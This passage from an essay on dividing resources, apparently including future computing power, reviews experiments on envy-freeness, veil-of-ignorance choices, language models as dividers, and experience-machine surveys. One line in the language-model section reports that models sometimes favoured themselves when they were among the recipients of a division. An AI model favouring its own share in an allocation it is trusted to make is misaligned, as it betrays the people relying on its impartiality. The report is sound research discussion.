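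The exact rates of envy would not carry over to a larger division, because the researchers chose preferences that made lying profitable. The effect of adding people is more informative. Envy was higher with four players than with three in both procedures that the experiment tested at two sizes. Among billions of shares, almost anyone with a proportional share could probably find one they liked better. This matters for Even and Paz's method, which guarantees only proportional shares but is the one that could be used to question everyone in the world in half an hour. However, an experiment with four players cannot show whether people would mind a stranger in another galaxy having the better share.

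### Equal shares or envy-free ones

At Essex, 48% of participants said they would rather have bargained directly with their opponents, while 29% preferred the procedures. *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2007) reports an earlier experiment in which 204 people in Bonn bargained by anonymous chat over how to divide objects, in pairs or groups of three. A group that failed to agree in time got nothing for that round.

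The researchers gave each person different values for the objects, so that an equal division and an envy-free one could come apart. In one problem, three people had to share three objects and 8 units of money:

| | Object A | Object B | Object C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If the three people take A, B and C in that order, they have 45, 40 and 45 points before dividing the money. Giving 6 units to the second person and 1 to each of the others brings everyone to 46 points. But the third person still envies the first, because A is worth 50 points to them. Ending the envy would require giving the third person at least 5 more units of money than the first, which would make the totals unequal. Eight of the 16 groups chose 46 points each, and none gave the third person enough money to end the envy.

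Across all the problems, the groups' agreements had these properties:

| | Pareto efficient | As equal as possible | Envy-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 85% | 70% | 51% |
| Groups of three | 92% | 70% | 31% |

The last figure even includes some agreements that used money to reduce envy without ending it.

Envy had a small effect of its own. In three of the problems for pairs, the most equal efficient division was also envy-free, and 66 of 70 pairs chose it. In three similar problems, the most equal division left one person envious, but 62 of 70 pairs still chose it. Four pairs chose an envy-free division with a gap of 17 points between the two people. Herreiner and Puppe conclude that people use freedom from envy mainly to decide between divisions that are otherwise about equally good.

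Every point was worth the same amount of cash to everyone, so people who equalised points also equalised pay. The result does not show that they would give Oscar nine times as much computing power as Lena to make their welfare equal. It is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against equal-budget markets and the more elaborate cake-cutting methods, whose main attraction is that nobody envies anybody.

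Unlike the owners of private worlds, the participants could also see one another's points. Herreiner and Puppe suggest that freedom from envy might matter more when people know little about what others want, because each person can check for envy using only their own preferences.

### Choosing a rule without knowing one's place

People who know what they stand to gain may favour the rule that suits them. Rawls argued that behind a veil of ignorance, people would choose the rule that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that they would choose the rule that makes people best off on average.

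Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, tested these predictions on groups of five students at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. Each group discussed four principles for setting its members' pay:

- the highest possible average income
- the highest possible minimum income, or floor
- the highest average that still guaranteed a floor, at a level the group chose
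- the highest average that kept the gap between richest and poorest within a limit.

In most of the experiments, the researchers then picked a set of incomes that fitted the group's principle and assigned them to the members at random. In others, the members' pay depended on correcting spelling mistakes in difficult sociology texts, a task they didn't know about in advance.

Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 78% chose the highest average with a guaranteed floor. Ten groups chose Harsanyi's principle, and only one chose Rawls's. All 76 groups that had to decide unanimously and had no time limit reached a decision. The only groups that failed to agree were seven Polish groups that had to vote after five minutes.

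The groups disagreed more about how high the floor should be. The average was about $10,300 to $11,300 a year in North America, just above the study's poverty line of $10,000, and about $19,700 in Warsaw.

Setting this kind of floor at a gigawatt per person, the earlier illustration of a lavish private world, would use only one part in 47 million of the Sun's output. The principle gives much less guidance on dividing the rest. If the system measures shares in energy, the average is the same however it divides a fixed supply, so every division of the remainder does equally well. If it measures them in welfare, the remainder should go to whoever gets the most from it, which could mean Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries.

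The students' reasons might not apply here either. Many opposed a high floor or a ceiling because they wanted people to have an incentive to work, which would matter far less if machines did all the work.

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose a rule for an AI assistant. Across five online studies, 2,508 participants each played a tree-harvesting game with three bots, though in four of the studies they believed the bots were people. The four players had fields of unequal quality. The assistant could either help the players with the worst fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. Some participants chose the rule before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

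If the veil of ignorance had an odds ratio of 2.6, for example, it would turn an even split between the two rules into 72% in favor of helping the worst-off.

| Study | What was different | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | Larger sample | 2.6 |
| 3 | Participants played the game in real time | 2.2 |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
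| 5 | The rules were called "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

Most people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, but they had only two options. Someone who wanted a decent minimum for everyone and then the highest average could not choose that, and might well have chosen to help the worst-off as the closest option. The result may therefore support Rawls against Frohlich and Oppenheimer less than it seems to.

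People who had chosen behind the veil were also more likely to stick to their choice. After the game, the researchers gave participants a new field and asked which rule they would want in another round. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off now had a good field and would lose by repeating that choice. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil repeated it, compared with 30% of the others. However, the extra round was hypothetical and the bonus in the real one was at most £1.50, so people might be less likely to stick to their choice when far more is at stake.

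Weidinger and colleagues think the veil works mainly by making people consider fairness. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in their choices, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. But people gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a decision made for other reasons.

In the fifth study, the veil had no clear effect once the descriptions of the rules were removed, even though participants still saw charts of what each player would receive and the sample was almost as large as in the first study. This suggests that the veil's effect may depend on how the rules are described. *Biases in choices about fairness* (Michaelson, 2015) also found that several biases known from decisions about risk affect people's views on how to distribute resources. If people voted on a rule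 for dividing the universe, the wording of the ballot could affect the result.

In both experiments, everyone behind the veil knew they would be one of a fixed group, so the results cannot show what people would choose if they might turn out to be born after the division or be one of Mara's copies.

### Language models as dividers

An AI system would have to divide the computing power, and it might not choose as people would. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave four language models ten problems that economics and law students had already answered in a questionnaire study, *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2007). Each model answered each problem 100 times.

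One problem was almost the same as the Bonn example, but with 5 units of money. Giving all the money to the second person makes everyone exactly equal at 45 points, while giving it to the third person removes all envy. People and models proposed these two divisions at very different rates:

| | Everyone equal | Nobody envious |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 4% |
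| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 0% |

In another problem, about a third of people chose the only perfectly equal division. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. Across the ten problems, the models mostly gave efficient answers and proposed envy-free divisions much more often than equal ones. They still ignored equal divisions when the researchers made every alternative in two of the problems far more unequal.

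The results changed when the models could pick from a menu of four or five divisions. GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal division more than 60% of the time in each of the five problems tested, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still chose it less than 2% of the time, and Gemini usually chose the division with the highest total.

GPT-4o and Claude may therefore have failed to find equal divisions rather than rejected them. In their explanations, the models often assigned objects one at a time to people who valued them highly, which tends to produce a high total value but seldom an equal division. They also made mistakes when comparing numbers.

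Several changes to the instructions affected the answers:

- When the researchers did not ask for a fair division, the models mostly maximised total welfare.
- Telling a model to care about equality had little effect. GPT-4o then gave the most equal division about 17% of the time, and the others did much worse.
- When a model was one of the people receiving a share, it sometimes favoured itself and sometimes sacrificed its own interests. Taking part made no significant difference to people's answers.
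- Changing the order of the objects or people could change the division.
- Telling a model how many people had chosen each option changed which one it picked most often.

The last two would be especially troubling in a system that divided resources among billions of people. Nobody's share should depend on their position in a list, and a model that follows the majority could neglect people with unusual tastes.

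All four models date from 2024, and today's models are far better at arithmetic. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) compares how people and models judge the fairness of the same allocations. Because the models don't have to work out a division, this is a better way to examine which standard of fairness they apply. According to the study, people consider more than their self-interest when they judge their own share in such problems.

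A system able to run the world's computers could easily find an equal division, so Hosseini and Khanna's menu test is more relevant to it than their main test. In the menu test, whether a model chose equality or the highest total depended on which company had built it. Training a model to imitate people would not settle this choice either, because people's answers varied. When Hosseini and Khanna grouped the human answers by exactly which fairness and efficiency tests each one passed, the largest group contained only 12% of the answers.

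### How many people would want a private world

All the proposals for private worlds assume that many people would want one. The closest evidence comes from surveys about the experience machine, which Nozick imagined in 1974. The machine gives people whatever experiences they like, and they believe everything is real while they are connected. Nozick expected most of us to refuse it, because we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

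Survey results seem at first to support his view. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's version of the thought experiment to 79 first-year students, and 84% preferred reality.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. In one version, they would wake up as prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and only 3 of 24 chose to leave. This result is weak evidence about how people view simulations, since hardly anyone wants to be in prison. In a more neutral version, students were told only that life outside was not at all like the life they had known, and 59% chose to stay in the machine. Basil Smith asked a similar question of a broader group of people in two countries, and 71% chose to stay.

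One explanation is status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for things to stay as they are. Weijers tried to reduce it by asking what a stranger should do and wording the choice so that neither option was the status quo, and also removed some distracting details. Together, these changes reduced the share of people favoring reality by 40 percentage points, to a little under half.

Another explanation, from Smith, is that people do not want to lose their friends and family. They would lose everyone they know by leaving De Brigard's machine, just as they would by entering Nozick's.

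Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested this with a machine very like a private world. It serves one person, who meets improved versions of the people they love but never the real ones. The survey asked Americans recruited online what would be best for them, ignoring the effect on others:

| Situation | Respondents | Should enter | Should stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of what friends and family do | 140 | 42% | 58% |
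| Friends and family have each entered their own machine | 101 | 68% | 32% |

In the first version, people who were more interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed more often in the past week were more likely to favour entering. These links are tentative because Weijers had not yet corrected for the large number of characteristics tested.

The surveys probably underestimate the appeal of private worlds in some ways. Weijers's machine was permanent and allowed no real company, whereas the owner of a private world could invite friends in and might be free to leave. But recommending a machine in a survey is easier than entering one, and Smith doubted that anyone answering a questionnaire could think as they would if the choice were real.

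The difference between the two versions also suggests that demand could grow as more people enter private worlds, because each person who enters gives their friends less reason to stay outside. If the American figures held worldwide, about 3.4 billion people would favour entering in the first situation and 5.6 billion in the second. The other 2.6 billion would still want to live in the physical world, and they would need a share of its land, matter and energy, either in addition to computer time or instead of it.
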